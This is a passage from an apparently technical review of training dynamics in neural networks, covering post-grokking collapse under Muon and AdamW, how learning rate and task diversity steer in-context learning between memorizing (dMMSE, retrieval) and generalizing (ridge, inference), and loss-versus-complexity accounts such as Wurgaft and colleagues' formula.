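All nine Muon configurations that Janati and colleagues tried lost accuracy at some point after grokking, as did four of the seven AdamW configurations that grokked. Wang had described Muon's solutions as stable, but had trained for fewer steps. In a separate sweep at the same learning rate, Muon again reached 95% accuracy after 1,856 steps on average but did not stay above it until step 4,744.

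To locate the damage, Janati and colleagues swapped parts between versions of five networks from immediately before and after the step at which each failed. The old readout, the final layer that turns features into answers, still worked on the new features, but the new readout failed on the old features. In these networks Muon trained the hidden matrices and AdamW trained the readout, so the harmful update came from AdamW. Fresh readouts fitted to the collapsed networks' features, using only training examples, restored accuracy on withheld pairs to at least 98.2%. A phase diagram based on accuracy alone would show such a network as a failure even though it still has features that generalize.

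Rounding errors contributed to these failures. When the training loss is close to zero, standard 32-bit arithmetic slightly distorts its gradient, and Adam's division can amplify the distortion. With a more accurate calculation from step 6,000 onward, none of five networks had collapsed by step 100,000. Cutting Muon's learning rate to a tenth instead prevented none of the five collapses. But the more accurate calculation did not prevent collapse in four new runs where the networks also normalized their features. These runs collapsed through updates to the embeddings instead.

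### Learning rate, annealing and batch noise

The learning rate can change which solution an optimizer reaches. In the earlier example with input (1, 2) and target 1, suppose training starts from the weights (1, 1) and multiplies each weight's gradient by the weight itself. This is the sparsity rule above with β = 1, which Gunasekar and colleagues studied as a case of natural gradient descent. With extremely small steps, the weights end at (0.5, 0.25). With squared error and a learning rate of 0.1, they reach (0.6, 0.2) in a single step. Both solutions fit the example perfectly, but for the input (2, 1) they give 1.25 and 1.4. They differ because the multipliers change as the weights move, while a single large step uses only their initial values. Plain gradient descent has no such multipliers, so from the same start it ends at (0.6, 0.2) at any learning rate that converges.

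In networks with more than one layer, the learning rate η also limits where plain gradient descent can settle. A minimum is stable only if its sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss there, is below 2/η. Suppose a model multiplies two weights, a and b, and has to output 1. With the loss ½(ab − 1)², the sharpness at a solution is a² + b². At a learning rate of 0.5 the limit is 4, so training can settle at (1, 1), where the sharpness is 2, but not at (2, 0.5), where it is 4.25. Lowering the learning rate during training (annealing) raises this limit, but by then the weights may already be near a flatter solution.

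Small batches are thought to have a similar effect, because their noisy gradients can push the weights out of narrow minima. Pascanu and colleagues cite this as a case of training itself favoring some solutions, but note a dispute over whether sharpness is well defined. The example above illustrates the problem, since (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) compute the same function but differ in sharpness. Favoring flat minima therefore does not necessarily mean favoring a different algorithm.

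Some experiments find that the learning rate affects what a network learns. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that large learning rates make networks less reliant on misleading correlations and easier to compress. The ratio of learning rates between parts of a network can also matter, as it did for the decoder and embeddings in Liu and colleagues' grokking experiments.

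The large comparisons of annealing and batch size mostly concern loss. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of different optimizers can cross several times while the learning rate falls, so a ranking from the middle of training may not hold at the end. They also disagree with *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), which ranked two optimizers that reduce gradient noise above Muon. They attribute much of the disagreement to batch size. Noise reduction helps more when batches are small, and the other benchmark tuned its small models with at most 0.1 million tokens (pieces of text) per batch, compared with at least 0.4 million in Wen and colleagues' runs.

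Researchers can check the learned solution itself on modular addition. Wang trained networks on this task at three learning rates spanning a tenfold range, but compared the embeddings' frequencies at only one of them.

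## Task diversity: Bayesian or ridge-like in-context learning

A network trained on many tasks may learn only those tasks, or it may learn a method that also solves new ones. Which it learns depends on task diversity, the number of distinct tasks in the training data. In-context linear regression is a good test case because formulas give the best possible predictions for each outcome, so researchers can compare a trained network's predictions with both.

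### Two predictors from two priors

Each task is a vector w of D numbers. The network reads a sequence x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, in which each x is a vector of D random numbers and

$$y = w\cdot x + \varepsilon$$

where ε is Gaussian noise with variance σ². At each position, the network has to predict y from the new x and the earlier pairs. It never sees w, which stays the same within a sequence but changes between sequences.

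Before training, the experimenter draws M tasks from a standard normal distribution. Each training sequence uses one of them, picked at random, with fresh inputs and noise. No sequence repeats, so the network can memorize the tasks but not the individual answers.

For squared error, the best estimate of w is an average over all possible tasks, each weighted by its probability given the examples so far. By Bayes' rule, this probability is proportional to the task's prior probability times its likelihood, which measures how well the task fits the examples:

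$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w\cdot x_j)^2\Big)$$

Suppose only the M training tasks can occur. They are equally common, so the prior cancels and each task's weight is its share of the total likelihood:

$$\hat w_{\text{dMMSE}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp\big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w^{(i)}\cdot x_j)^2\big)}{\sum_{l}\exp\big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w^{(l)}\cdot x_j)^2\big)}$$

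The abbreviation stands for discrete minimum mean squared error.

Now suppose any task from the standard normal distribution can occur. The prior is then proportional to $e^{-\lVert w\rVert^2/2}$, and multiplying it by the likelihood gives the exponential of

$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\Big[\sum_j (y_j - w\cdot x_j)^2 + \sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2\Big]$$

As a function of w, this exponential is another Gaussian, so its average lies at its peak, where the bracket is smallest. Setting the gradient of the bracket to zero gives

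$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

where the rows of X are the inputs, y lists their targets and I is the identity matrix. Statisticians call this ridge regression. It fits the examples while penalizing large entries in w.

A one-dimensional case shows how much the two predictors can differ. Suppose the training tasks are w = 1 and w = −1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the only example so far is x = 1, y = 0.6. The likelihoods are 0.73 for w = 1 and 0.006 for w = −1, so dMMSE puts 99% of the weight on w = 1 and estimates 0.98. Ridge estimates 0.6/1.25 = 0.48. If the sequence comes from the training task w = 1, dMMSE is off by 0.02 and ridge by 0.52. If it comes from a new task with w = 0.6, dMMSE is off by 0.38 and ridge by 0.12. More examples don't help dMMSE on the new task, since after ten such examples it estimates 1.00, while ridge estimates 0.59.

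### The task diversity threshold

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on different numbers of tasks and compared them with the Bayesian and ridge predictors. The main experiments used 8-dimensional tasks, sequences of up to 16 examples, a noise variance of 0.25 and an 8-layer transformer. Training lasted 500,000 steps with 256 sequences per step, or 128 million sequences.

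With up to about 64 training tasks, the network's error closely followed that of dMMSE. It was about as low as possible on the training tasks and much higher than ridge's on new ones. With more tasks, the network's predictions approached ridge's. dMMSE also approaches ridge as the number of tasks grows, since a large sample of tasks resembles the distribution it came from, but the network did so with far fewer tasks.

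At a fixed amount of training, this change is smooth and could be a crossover. Raventós and colleagues therefore varied the amount of data per task by raising the number of sequences per step from 256 to 512 and 1,024. Below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), more data per task brought the network closer to dMMSE. Above the threshold, it brought the network closer to ridge, on new tasks and even on the training tasks. Doubling the number of training steps, instead of raising the number of sequences per step, gave the same threshold.

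If both trends continue, the change from dMMSE to ridge gets steeper as the data per task increase and becomes a jump in the limit of infinite data, so Raventós and colleagues call it a phase transition. The test resembles Bi and colleagues' finite-size test of grokking, with the amount of data per task as the "size". The jump is an extrapolation, because that amount varied only fourfold.

The network might have had too little training to reach dMMSE. To check, Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller, 4-layer transformer for up to 2 million steps. Its threshold was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. Below the threshold, its predictions first approached ridge and then moved away. Above it, they kept approaching ridge until training ended. However, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, later observed a slow return toward memorization even at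 high diversity.

The threshold also rose with the dimension of the tasks. It was roughly 2¹⁴ tasks in 8 dimensions, 2¹⁵ in 16 and 2¹⁶ in 32, so doubling the dimension about doubled the number of tasks needed. The number of examples and the noise increased with the dimension to keep the problems comparable. The threshold grew more slowly than the space of possible tasks, which expands exponentially with the dimension. With about a million training tasks, the network stayed close to ridge in all three cases, while dMMSE moved further from ridge as the dimension increased.

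Increasing weight decay over a thousandfold range consistently lowered the threshold, but the networks also performed worse. Making the small transformer wider or deeper raised the threshold, but widening the main one had no effect. A plausible reason is that the small transformer has too little capacity to store many tasks, so extra capacity lets it keep memorizing at higher task diversity.

### A predictor with a higher training loss

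Ridge-like behavior is surprising because it gives a higher training loss than dMMSE, which is by construction the best predictor for the training tasks. A network that fully minimized its training loss would match dMMSE, but above the threshold, networks trained on more data moved away from it.

Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network memorizes the training tasks imprecisely by comparing it with a smoothed dMMSE, which replaces each training task with a small Gaussian cloud around it. The transformer predicted new tasks better, even when they chose the cloud width that gave smoothed dMMSE its best results on new tasks. They also tested tasks halfway between two training tasks. With 32 training tasks, the transformer did no better than dMMSE on these. With 1,024, it did better than dMMSE but worse than ridge, and with 32,768 it matched ridge.

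Task diversity also affected the networks' weights. When Raventós and colleagues gradually blended the weights of a network trained on many tasks with those of one trained on unlimited tasks, the training loss stayed low throughout. When they did the same with networks trained on fewer than 2¹³ tasks, the loss became high partway through. High-diversity networks therefore seem to end up in the same region of weight space as networks trained on unlimited tasks.

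Wurgaft and colleagues explain the preference for ridge as a tradeoff between loss and complexity. In their model, a network's predictions are a weighted average of a memorizing predictor (here dMMSE) and a generalizing one (here ridge). The relative weight is

$$\log\frac{p(\text{memorizing})}{p(\text{generalizing})} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K$$

where N is the number of training steps, ΔL is the amount by which memorizing lowers the training loss, and ΔK is its extra complexity. With more tasks, ΔK grows because the memorizing predictor has to store each one, and ΔL shrinks because the two predictors become more alike. Both changes favor ridge. The argument resembles Varma and colleagues' efficiency account of grokking.

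With three constants fitted to part of the training runs, the formula explained on average 97% of the variance in the transformers' regression predictions, including predictions from runs not used for fitting. The complexity term is less well supported. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated it by compressing code and data for each predictor, and they acknowledge that this may not reflect how hard the predictor is for a transformer to implement.

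A network whose average error falls between those of the two predictors may have memorized some training tasks and treat the rest as new, rather than using a weighted average of the predictors. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studied networks trained on finite sets of Markov chains, random sequences in which the next symbol depends on the current one. With more than about 256 chains, the networks could memorize only some of them, and a linear extrapolation suggests that they would memorize none above about 5,000.

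### What "Bayesian" and "ridge-like" mean

The title of the 2023 paper by Raventós and colleagues describes ridge-like learning as non-Bayesian, meaning that the network is not Bayesian with respect to the tasks in its training data. Ridge is still the exact Bayesian answer under a Gaussian prior, just as dMMSE is under a prior limited to the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. If these include a prior preference for simple predictors, learning ridge can be the Bayesian choice despite its higher training loss.

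The networks can also learn a non-Gaussian implicit prior from their training tasks. When Raventós and colleagues drew the tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, networks above the threshold approached the best predictor for that distribution instead of ridge.

A close match to ridge shows which tasks a network can handle, but the network may be using a different algorithm. Its predictions may also differ from ridge's on unusual inputs. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025), a 12-layer transformer trained on a related regression problem generalized poorly when the targets came from a different distribution. Gradient descent, a standard method for such problems, does not have this weakness, so the transformer had probably learned a different algorithm.

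### A solvable model with linear attention

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, derived the transition for a much simpler network. Linear attention omits the normalization step of standard attention, and for this task its prediction reduces, apart from one minor term, to

$$\hat y = x^{\top}\,\Gamma\,\Big(\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell} y_i x_i\Big)$$

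where x is the new input, ℓ is the number of examples and Γ is a d × d matrix that training determines. The sum in brackets is a rough estimate of the task vector, up to scale, and Γ corrects it.

Lu and colleagues let the dimension d go to infinity while holding ℓ/d, k/d and n/d² constant, where k is the number of training tasks and n is the number of training sequences. They use these ratios because estimating a vector of d numbers takes on the order of d examples, learning how tasks vary in d dimensions takes on the order of d tasks, and fitting the d² entries of Γ takes on the order of d² training sequences.

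Their order parameter is the error on new tasks minus the error on training tasks. With very long contexts and very many training sequences, it becomes

$$g = \begin{cases}(1-\kappa)\left(1+\dfrac{\rho}{1+\rho}\,c\right) & \kappa<1\\[4pt] 0 & \kappa>1\end{cases}$$

where κ = k/d, ρ is the noise variance and c is the ratio of n/d² to ℓ/d. The gap closes when there are as many tasks as dimensions. Without noise, 60 tasks in 100 dimensions leave a gap of 0.4, or 40% of the variance of the targets. This is also the share of directions that the 60 tasks leave uncovered. The gap falls continuously to zero and has a kink at κ = 1, so this is a true phase transition but not a jump. With contexts of finite length, the gap instead shrinks gradually, in proportion to 1/κ when κ is large. A dMMSE predictor would need exponentially many tasks to close it.

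Parts of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations agreed with the formulas. Lu and colleagues also trained nonlinear transformers in 20, 40 and 80 dimensions. The gap depended on k/d in nearly the same way in all three and closed somewhat below κ = 1. Wu, Zou and colleagues had already proved in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (2023) that a single layer of linear attention needs only a small number of independent tasks to come close to the best ridge predictor.

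The threshold is proportional to the dimension in both the theory and the 2023 experiments, but in 8 dimensions the theory puts it at 8 tasks, while Raventós and colleagues found it above 16,000. Part of the difference arises because Lu and colleagues locate the point where the gap between new and training tasks closes, whereas the 2023 threshold is the point where more data per task stops favoring memorization. The networks also differ in what they can memorize. Linear attention can store tasks only in the matrix Γ and cannot compute the exponential weights of dMMSE, while an 8-layer transformer can imitate dMMSE well. The solvable model therefore explains how the number of tasks should scale with dimension, but it can't be used to estimate the threshold for a full transformer.

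*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) extends this kind of theory to nonlinear targets and compares a kernel learner with a feature learner. With the total number of training prompts fixed, training on more tasks narrowed the gap in performance between training tasks and new tasks for both learners. The kernel learner got better on new tasks but worse on the training tasks, while the feature learner mainly improved on new tasks. How much performance a network loses on its training tasks by generalizing may therefore depend on whether it can adapt its features.

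### Which tasks, as well as how many

Task diversity depends on how much the tasks differ as well as how many there are. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) separated these two kinds of diversity in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* They used task vectors of length 1 and trained each transformer only on those within a certain angle of a fixed direction. These vectors form a cap on a sphere. The cap covers half the sphere at 90° and all of it at 180°.

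In ten dimensions, networks trained on tasks from caps smaller than about 120° solved new tasks inside the cap but did worse outside it. Networks trained on larger caps solved tasks anywhere on the sphere, including those opposite the center of the cap. With noise of variance 0.25, the threshold was about 135°. The threshold stayed near 120° in other dimensions, down to three, and in networks with two, three or ten layers. But a 120° cap covers 75% of the sphere in three dimensions and 94% in ten, so the threshold doesn't correspond to a fixed share of the tasks.

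These networks also depart from the best predictor for their training data. A Bayesian predictor whose prior is limited to the cap gives no weight to tasks outside it, so it fails on the opposite side however many examples it receives. The transformers did better there once the cap reached about 45°. With only a few examples, specialized networks trained on narrow caps beat ordinary least squares on tasks inside the cap.

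Goddard and colleagues then varied both the angle and the number of tasks (from 4 to 2,048) across 480 networks. The phase diagram has three regions. With too few tasks, the networks did well only on the tasks they had seen. With many tasks from a narrow cap, they also solved new tasks inside the cap, and with many tasks from a wide cap, they solved tasks everywhere. The boundary of the last region is diagonal, so it depends on both the number of tasks and the angle. Its exact position also depends on the chosen cut-off, a normalized error of 0.01.

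Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, point out that "task diversity" can also mean the number of different families of tasks. In their model, each family occupies its own subspace, a flat set of directions within the full space. Training on two families is enough for tasks that combine directions from both, even though such combinations never occur in training. For tasks tilted by an angle θ out of the combined subspace, the error with very long contexts is

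$$q\sin^2\theta + \sigma^2$$

where q is the dimension of the combined subspace. With q = 10 and no noise, a tilt of 30° gives an error of 2.5, a quarter of the error at 90°. They proved this for linear attention and found the same pattern in a small GPT-2 transformer.

Training on tasks that together span the whole space is not always enough for generalization, however. The tasks in a narrow cap span it, but the networks Goddard and colleagues trained on narrow caps did not generalize. Kwon and colleagues used families centered on zero, so each task was as likely as its opposite. In a narrow cap, all the tasks point roughly the same way, and a network can lower its training loss by relying on that shared direction.

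Training on more tasks can even make predictions worse. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) extended the linear attention theory to training tasks that vary more in some directions than in others. Adding training tasks lowered the error when the test tasks came from the same distribution, but could raise it when the test tasks lay in directions where the training tasks varied little. This is likely because a network trained on more tasks learns the training distribution more accurately, including how little the tasks vary in those directions. The alignment measure that predicts these effects in the theory also predicted the errors of nonlinear transformers.

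The shape of the distribution matters as well. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, derived a bound on how well an ideal Bayesian predictor can identify a task θ from T examples. Its main term is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{1}{\pi(\theta)}$$

where π(θ) is the prior density of the task, so rarer tasks require more examples. For a one-dimensional task at θ = 10, the logarithm is about 51 under a standard normal prior. Under a heavy-tailed prior with the same variance (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), it is about 10, so by this bound a fifth as many examples would do.

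Their regression experiments agreed with this. When every training sequence had a new task, transformers trained on heavy-tailed distributions did better on test tasks far from the center, and those trained on Gaussian tasks did better near it. But a small sample of tasks represents a heavy-tailed distribution less well. When Azizian and Hasan limited the number of training tasks enough, the heavy-tailed distributions lost their advantage on distant tasks.

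## Training time and model size in in-context learning

A network trained on a fixed set of tasks can first learn a method that works on new tasks and then replace it with one that works only on the training tasks. Longer training then makes generalization worse, which is the reverse of grokking.

### In-context learning that fades

In 2022, Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained transformers to label an image that followed a sequence of labeled images. A network could do this in context, by finding a similar image earlier in the sequence and copying its label, or from its weights, by memorizing which label belongs to which image. In some runs, in-context learning appeared and then faded. The fading was understandable because some training sequences in those runs contained no matching image, so the network had to memorize labels anyway.

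Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that in-context learning also faded when copying a label from the context was always enough to answer correctly. Every training sequence included three labeled images of the same handwritten character as the final image, which the model had to label. To test for copying, they gave the characters new labels at random, which made memorized labels useless. Accuracy on this test rose and then gradually fell, while the training loss kept improving. The 2022 experiments had used the same setting but stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked. Most of the new runs lasted up to 50 million steps.

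In-context learning faded more slowly when there were more kinds of characters. Singh and colleagues found that L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights similar to weight decay, stopped the fading for as long as they trained, unless the penalty was too strong. They infer that copying needs smaller weights than memorizing, which fits the efficiency account of grokking. Weight decay reduced the fading when applied to the feedforward layers, which process each position separately, but not when applied only to the attention layers.

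### A race between copying and memorizing

*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) uses learning speed to explain why copying develops at all if memorizing ends with a lower loss. In the paper's task, each of K random items has a fixed label, +1 or −1. The network sees N labeled items (usually 100) and then has to label a copy of one of them.

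They analyze a simplified network whose output is the sum of two parts. An attention part can copy the label from the context, and a feedforward part can memorize it. The parts share no weights, but they are trained on the same error. At first, the attention part learns at a rate proportional to

$$\frac{c}{N}$$

where c measures the error that memorization has not yet removed. As the feedforward part memorizes more labels, c falls and the attention part learns more slowly. If memorization finishes first, copying never develops.

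The threshold K* is the number of items at which the two parts take equally long. The time to learn copying is proportional to N. In separate experiments on feedforward networks, the time to memorize grew as K to the power 0.7. Setting the two equal gives

$$K^* \propto N^{1/0.7} \approx N^{1.43}$$

so doubling the context length should raise the threshold about 2.7-fold. In one-layer transformers, the measured exponent was 1.41. This is good evidence for a race, because the prediction came from measurements on a different kind of network. Limited capacity can't explain the threshold here, which was about 10,000 items, because the feedforward networks were able to memorize 50,000.

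Adding a penalty on the attention weights to the same model produces fading. Once the network can copy, little error remains, so memorization becomes very slow but does not stop. As the network memorizes more labels, copying lowers the loss less, and the penalty shrinks the attention weights until copying disappears.

Nguyen and Reddy reproduced the fading of in-context learning in their transformer by penalizing the attention weights more than the feedforward weights. This agrees with the experiments where Singh and colleagues applied weight decay to only some layers, but not with their standard runs, where in-context learning faded without any penalty. Nguyen and Reddy suggest, but did not test, that those runs faded because attention always puts a little weight on the wrong items, so memorized labels can eventually give a slightly lower loss.

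### Four algorithms for Markov chains

Networks can also learn any of more than two algorithms. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024), Park, Lubana and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of 4 to 2,048 Markov chains. Each chain has ten states and a matrix T of probabilities for moving between them.

A network can predict the next state by retrieval or by inference. In retrieval, it works out which training chains could have produced the sequence and averages their predictions, much as dMMSE does with regression tasks. Inference uses only the statistics of the sequence, so it also works on new chains, as ridge does on new tasks. Either method can use single states or pairs of neighboring states, which makes four algorithms.

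For retrieval, the weight of chain n is proportional to one of two likelihoods:

$$\text{single states: }\prod_j \pi_n(x_j)\qquad\qquad \text{pairs: }\prod_j T_n(x_{j-1},x_j)$$

Here $\pi_n(x)$ is the share of time that chain n spends in state x in the long run. For inference from single states, the prediction is how often each state has occurred so far. For inference from pairs, the probability that state j follows state i is

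$$\frac{1+\text{number of times } j \text{ followed } i}{k+\text{number of times any state followed } i}$$

where k is the number of states.

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and two training chains. One chain switches state with probability 0.9, and the other stays in the same state with probability 0.9. After the sequence ABABA, the four algorithms give B these probabilities:

| | Single states | Pairs |
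|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Inference | 0.40 | 0.75 |

Retrieval from single states can't distinguish the two chains, because both spend half their time in each state. Retrieval from pairs identifies the switching chain with near certainty. Inference from pairs also detects the switching, but its predictions are less certain because it has only four transitions to learn from. Retrieval from pairs is therefore the best algorithm for the training chains, and inference from pairs is best for new ones.

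Park and colleagues used two tests to make a phase diagram of training steps against number of training chains. In the first, they shuffled the states in a sequence, which should affect only algorithms that use pairs of consecutive states. In the second, they checked whether the network's predictions on a new chain were closer to the training chains than to an equally large set of random chains, as they should be if the network is using retrieval.

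Networks trained on few chains used retrieval, while those trained on many used inference from pairs once training had lasted long enough. With an intermediate number of chains, a network could go through several algorithms in one run. With 64 chains, it began with inference from single states and then moved on to inference from pairs. After about 1,000 steps, it slowly changed to retrieval from pairs, and its predictions for new chains got worse.

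To follow these changes, Park and colleagues approximated the network's predictions with a weighted average of the four algorithms' predictions, fitting the weights separately at each checkpoint. The average matched the network almost perfectly. Weights fitted only on sequences from the training chains also predicted when performance on new chains would improve or decline. The method describes how each algorithm's influence changes during training, but it can't forecast which will dominate because it needs new weights for every checkpoint.

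*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* reproduced the four phases and traced the circuits behind them, which cannot be identified by matching predictions alone. For inference from pairs, the network used an induction head, a pair of attention layers that find earlier occurrences of the current state and collect the states that followed them. For retrieval from pairs, it condensed the whole sequence into a task vector, a list of numbers that identifies the chain. A later feedforward layer used this vector and the current state to make a prediction. When the experimenters inserted the task vector from a chain B sequence while the network was processing a chain A sequence, the network made predictions as if the sequence came from chain B.

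However, the circuit does not determine whether a network generalizes. When the experimenters prevented the second attention layer from focusing on particular states, which rules out an induction head, a sufficiently wide network trained on enough chains still generalized using the task vector.

### Weighing loss against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues replace the separate weights for each checkpoint with the formula they also use to explain the preference for ridge. In full, the log-odds of the memorizing predictor M over the generalizing predictor G, after N training steps on D tasks, are

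$$\log\frac{p(M)}{p(G)} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

The formula treats training as Bayesian inference about which predictor to use. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds are then the sum of two terms.

The first term is the evidence from the data. An ideal Bayesian learner would gain ΔL, M's advantage in average training loss, from every sequence, so the term would grow in proportion to N. Networks learn less efficiently, and their loss typically falls as a power of training time, with exponent α. Adding up these diminishing gains gives $N^{1-\alpha}$, which is scaled by the constant γ. With α = 0.5, 100 times as many steps provide only ten times as much evidence.

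The second term is a prior preference for simple predictors. If K is the length of the shortest program that carries out a predictor, the predictor's prior probability is proportional to $2^{-K^\beta}$. The exponent β adjusts for how strongly a transformer penalizes complexity. The term $\Delta K(D)^\beta$ is shorthand for

$$\ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big)$$

No procedure can compute the shortest program in general, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimate K by compression. For each predictor, they bundle its Python code with any data it needs, compress the bundle with four standard programs and take the smallest result. The bundle for M includes a table of all the training tasks. With eight-dimensional regression tasks, this table has 512 numbers for 64 tasks and 32,768 numbers for 4,096 tasks. The bundle for G needs no such table, so its size doesn't depend on the number of tasks.

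The complexity term does not depend on training time, so it dominates early, when there is little evidence. This favors G. The evidence for M keeps growing, and the network switches when the two terms are equal:

$$N^* = \left(\frac{\Delta K(D)^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

More tasks delay the switch, because they raise the complexity term and lower ΔL. Suppose α = 0.5 and a larger set of tasks doubles the complexity term and halves ΔL. The fraction is then four times as large, and the switch takes 16 times as long to occur. A task diversity threshold can therefore appear simply because training ends before the switch.

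The formula is better supported by its fit to the data than by its derivation. The definition of γ includes a predictor's loss, but the formula uses the same γ for both predictors. If each predictor had its own γ, the evidence term would cancel.

### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, on a classification task like that of Nguyen and Reddy, and on estimating the mix of colored balls in an urn. They made 72 maps of training time against task diversity, each from 11 training runs, and varied the context length, task dimension and network width across maps. They fitted α, β and γ on 80% of the points in each map and used the rest to check the formula.

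The paper reports a mean R² of 0.97 for regression, a mean agreement of 0.92 for classification, and a mean rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns. Leaving out any of the three constants made the fit worse.

The formula fits a whole map with only three constants, which is impressive because fitting each point separately would take more than 900. But the held-out points come from the same maps as the fitted ones, so predicting them correctly is weaker evidence than predicting results under new conditions would be. The constants also differ between maps, so the formula can't yet predict what a new architecture will learn without some training runs on that architecture.

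Predicting when the switch happens is a harder test. In the urn task, the time of the switch grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks, as the formula implies. To observe the switch at high task diversity, Wurgaft and colleagues trained for 2 million steps with 256 tasks and 10 million steps with 512. The last two switches they observed came later than predicted.

The learning-rate schedule was partly responsible for the mismatch between the networks and the formula. At a constant learning rate, networks often stopped partway between the two predictors, although the formula predicts that they should eventually memorize completely. Lowering the rate during training brought some runs closer to the formula's prediction, but this effect faded in longer runs. In regression, the effect also depended on whether the initial warm-up, during which the learning rate rises, lasted 500 or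 5,000 steps.

The compression estimate does not account for the architecture, and it failed in three classification maps. When there were few tasks, the two predictors had about the same compressed size and nearly the same loss, so the formula did not strongly favor either one, but the transformers clearly memorized. Wurgaft and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five in those three maps.

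The formula also covers only two predictors. It can't describe the start of training, when a network follows neither, so Wurgaft and colleagues apply it only once the network's predictions are close to a mixture of the two. Extending it to the four algorithms for Markov chains should be possible, but they have not done so. They fitted and checked it only on sequences from training tasks, so the high scores do not measure how well it predicts the network's behavior on new tasks.

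### Complexity measured in the weights

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues had already proposed a tradeoff between loss and complexity in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), but their measure of complexity depends on the architecture. They trained two-layer transformers on 1 to 32,768 regression tasks, and on unlimited tasks. At intermediate task diversity, the networks first approached ridge regression and then turned toward dMMSE, a pattern they call transient ridge. Panwar and colleagues had observed it earlier.

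To find this pattern without assuming which predictors mattered, they recorded each network's answers to the same 512 sequences throughout training and computed the main directions in which these answers varied across all runs. The second direction roughly matched the difference between dMMSE and ridge. In a plot of the first two directions, the paths of networks with intermediate diversity curved toward ridge on their way to dMMSE. These two directions covered only 27.5% of the variation, so the plot leaves out much of what changed during training.

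Their explanation comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. For n training examples, a region of weight space around a solution has a cost of approximately

$$nL + \lambda \log n$$

and the Bayesian posterior favors the region with the lowest cost. L is the solution's loss. The local learning coefficient λ measures complexity by how quickly the volume of nearby, almost equally good weights shrinks as the standard for "almost" gets stricter. A solution that tolerates many changes to the weights has a low λ.

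Suppose dMMSE has a loss 0.01 lower than ridge but a λ that is 10 higher. At n = 1,000, its loss advantage is 10 and its extra complexity penalty is 69, so ridge is favored. At n = 10,000, the two amounts are 100 and 92, so dMMSE is favored. The switch happens because the loss advantage grows in proportion to n, while the complexity penalty grows only with the logarithm of n. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the complexity penalty stays constant instead, and the evidence grows more slowly than the number of training steps.

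Carroll and colleagues estimated λ from their trained transformers and report that the results support this explanation. λ has the advantage of reflecting how a particular network implements a solution, but estimating it requires a trained network, whereas compression applies directly to the ideal predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore describe Carroll and colleagues' analysis as qualitative. Both accounts assume that gradient training behaves approximately like Bayesian inference, which has no built-in way to represent one circuit learning faster than another.

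### Changing the speed of one circuit

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* directly tests whether the speed of learning an algorithm affects which one a network learns. In its standard Markov chain setup, networks trained on more than about 94 chains formed an induction head and learned inference from pairs, while those trained on fewer learned retrieval directly. Above this threshold, the time to form the induction head did not depend on the number of chains, but memorizing took longer with more chains.

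The experimenters then slowed the induction head by reducing one part of the gradient in the first attention layer. This left the architecture, the data and the loss of every predictor unchanged, but the threshold about doubled. In another experiment, they sped up memorization by giving the last feedforward layer the identity of the chain that had produced the sequence, and the threshold rose tenfold.

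A race between circuits would produce both results. The first is hard to explain by loss and complexity alone, since neither had changed. Wurgaft and colleagues allow the constants in their formula to depend on the training procedure, so they could refit them to match this result, but the formula would not have predicted the shift.

How quickly each circuit forms seems to determine only which one appears first. With more than 94 chains, many networks still changed from inference to retrieval later in training, because retrieval gives a lower training loss.

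### Wider networks

Greater width usually favors memorizing in these experiments. When Park and colleagues increased the embedding size from 64 to 256, networks needed 1,024 chains instead of 64 before inference from pairs appeared. They attribute this to faster memorization in larger networks. Simplifying the task had a similar effect. With two states per chain instead of ten, inference from pairs almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains.

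Wurgaft and colleagues also found that networks with wider feedforward layers memorized more. In their formula, the fitted β fell exponentially with width, so the penalty on complexity was weaker in wider networks. This describes the effect but does not explain it, because β is fitted to the networks' behavior.

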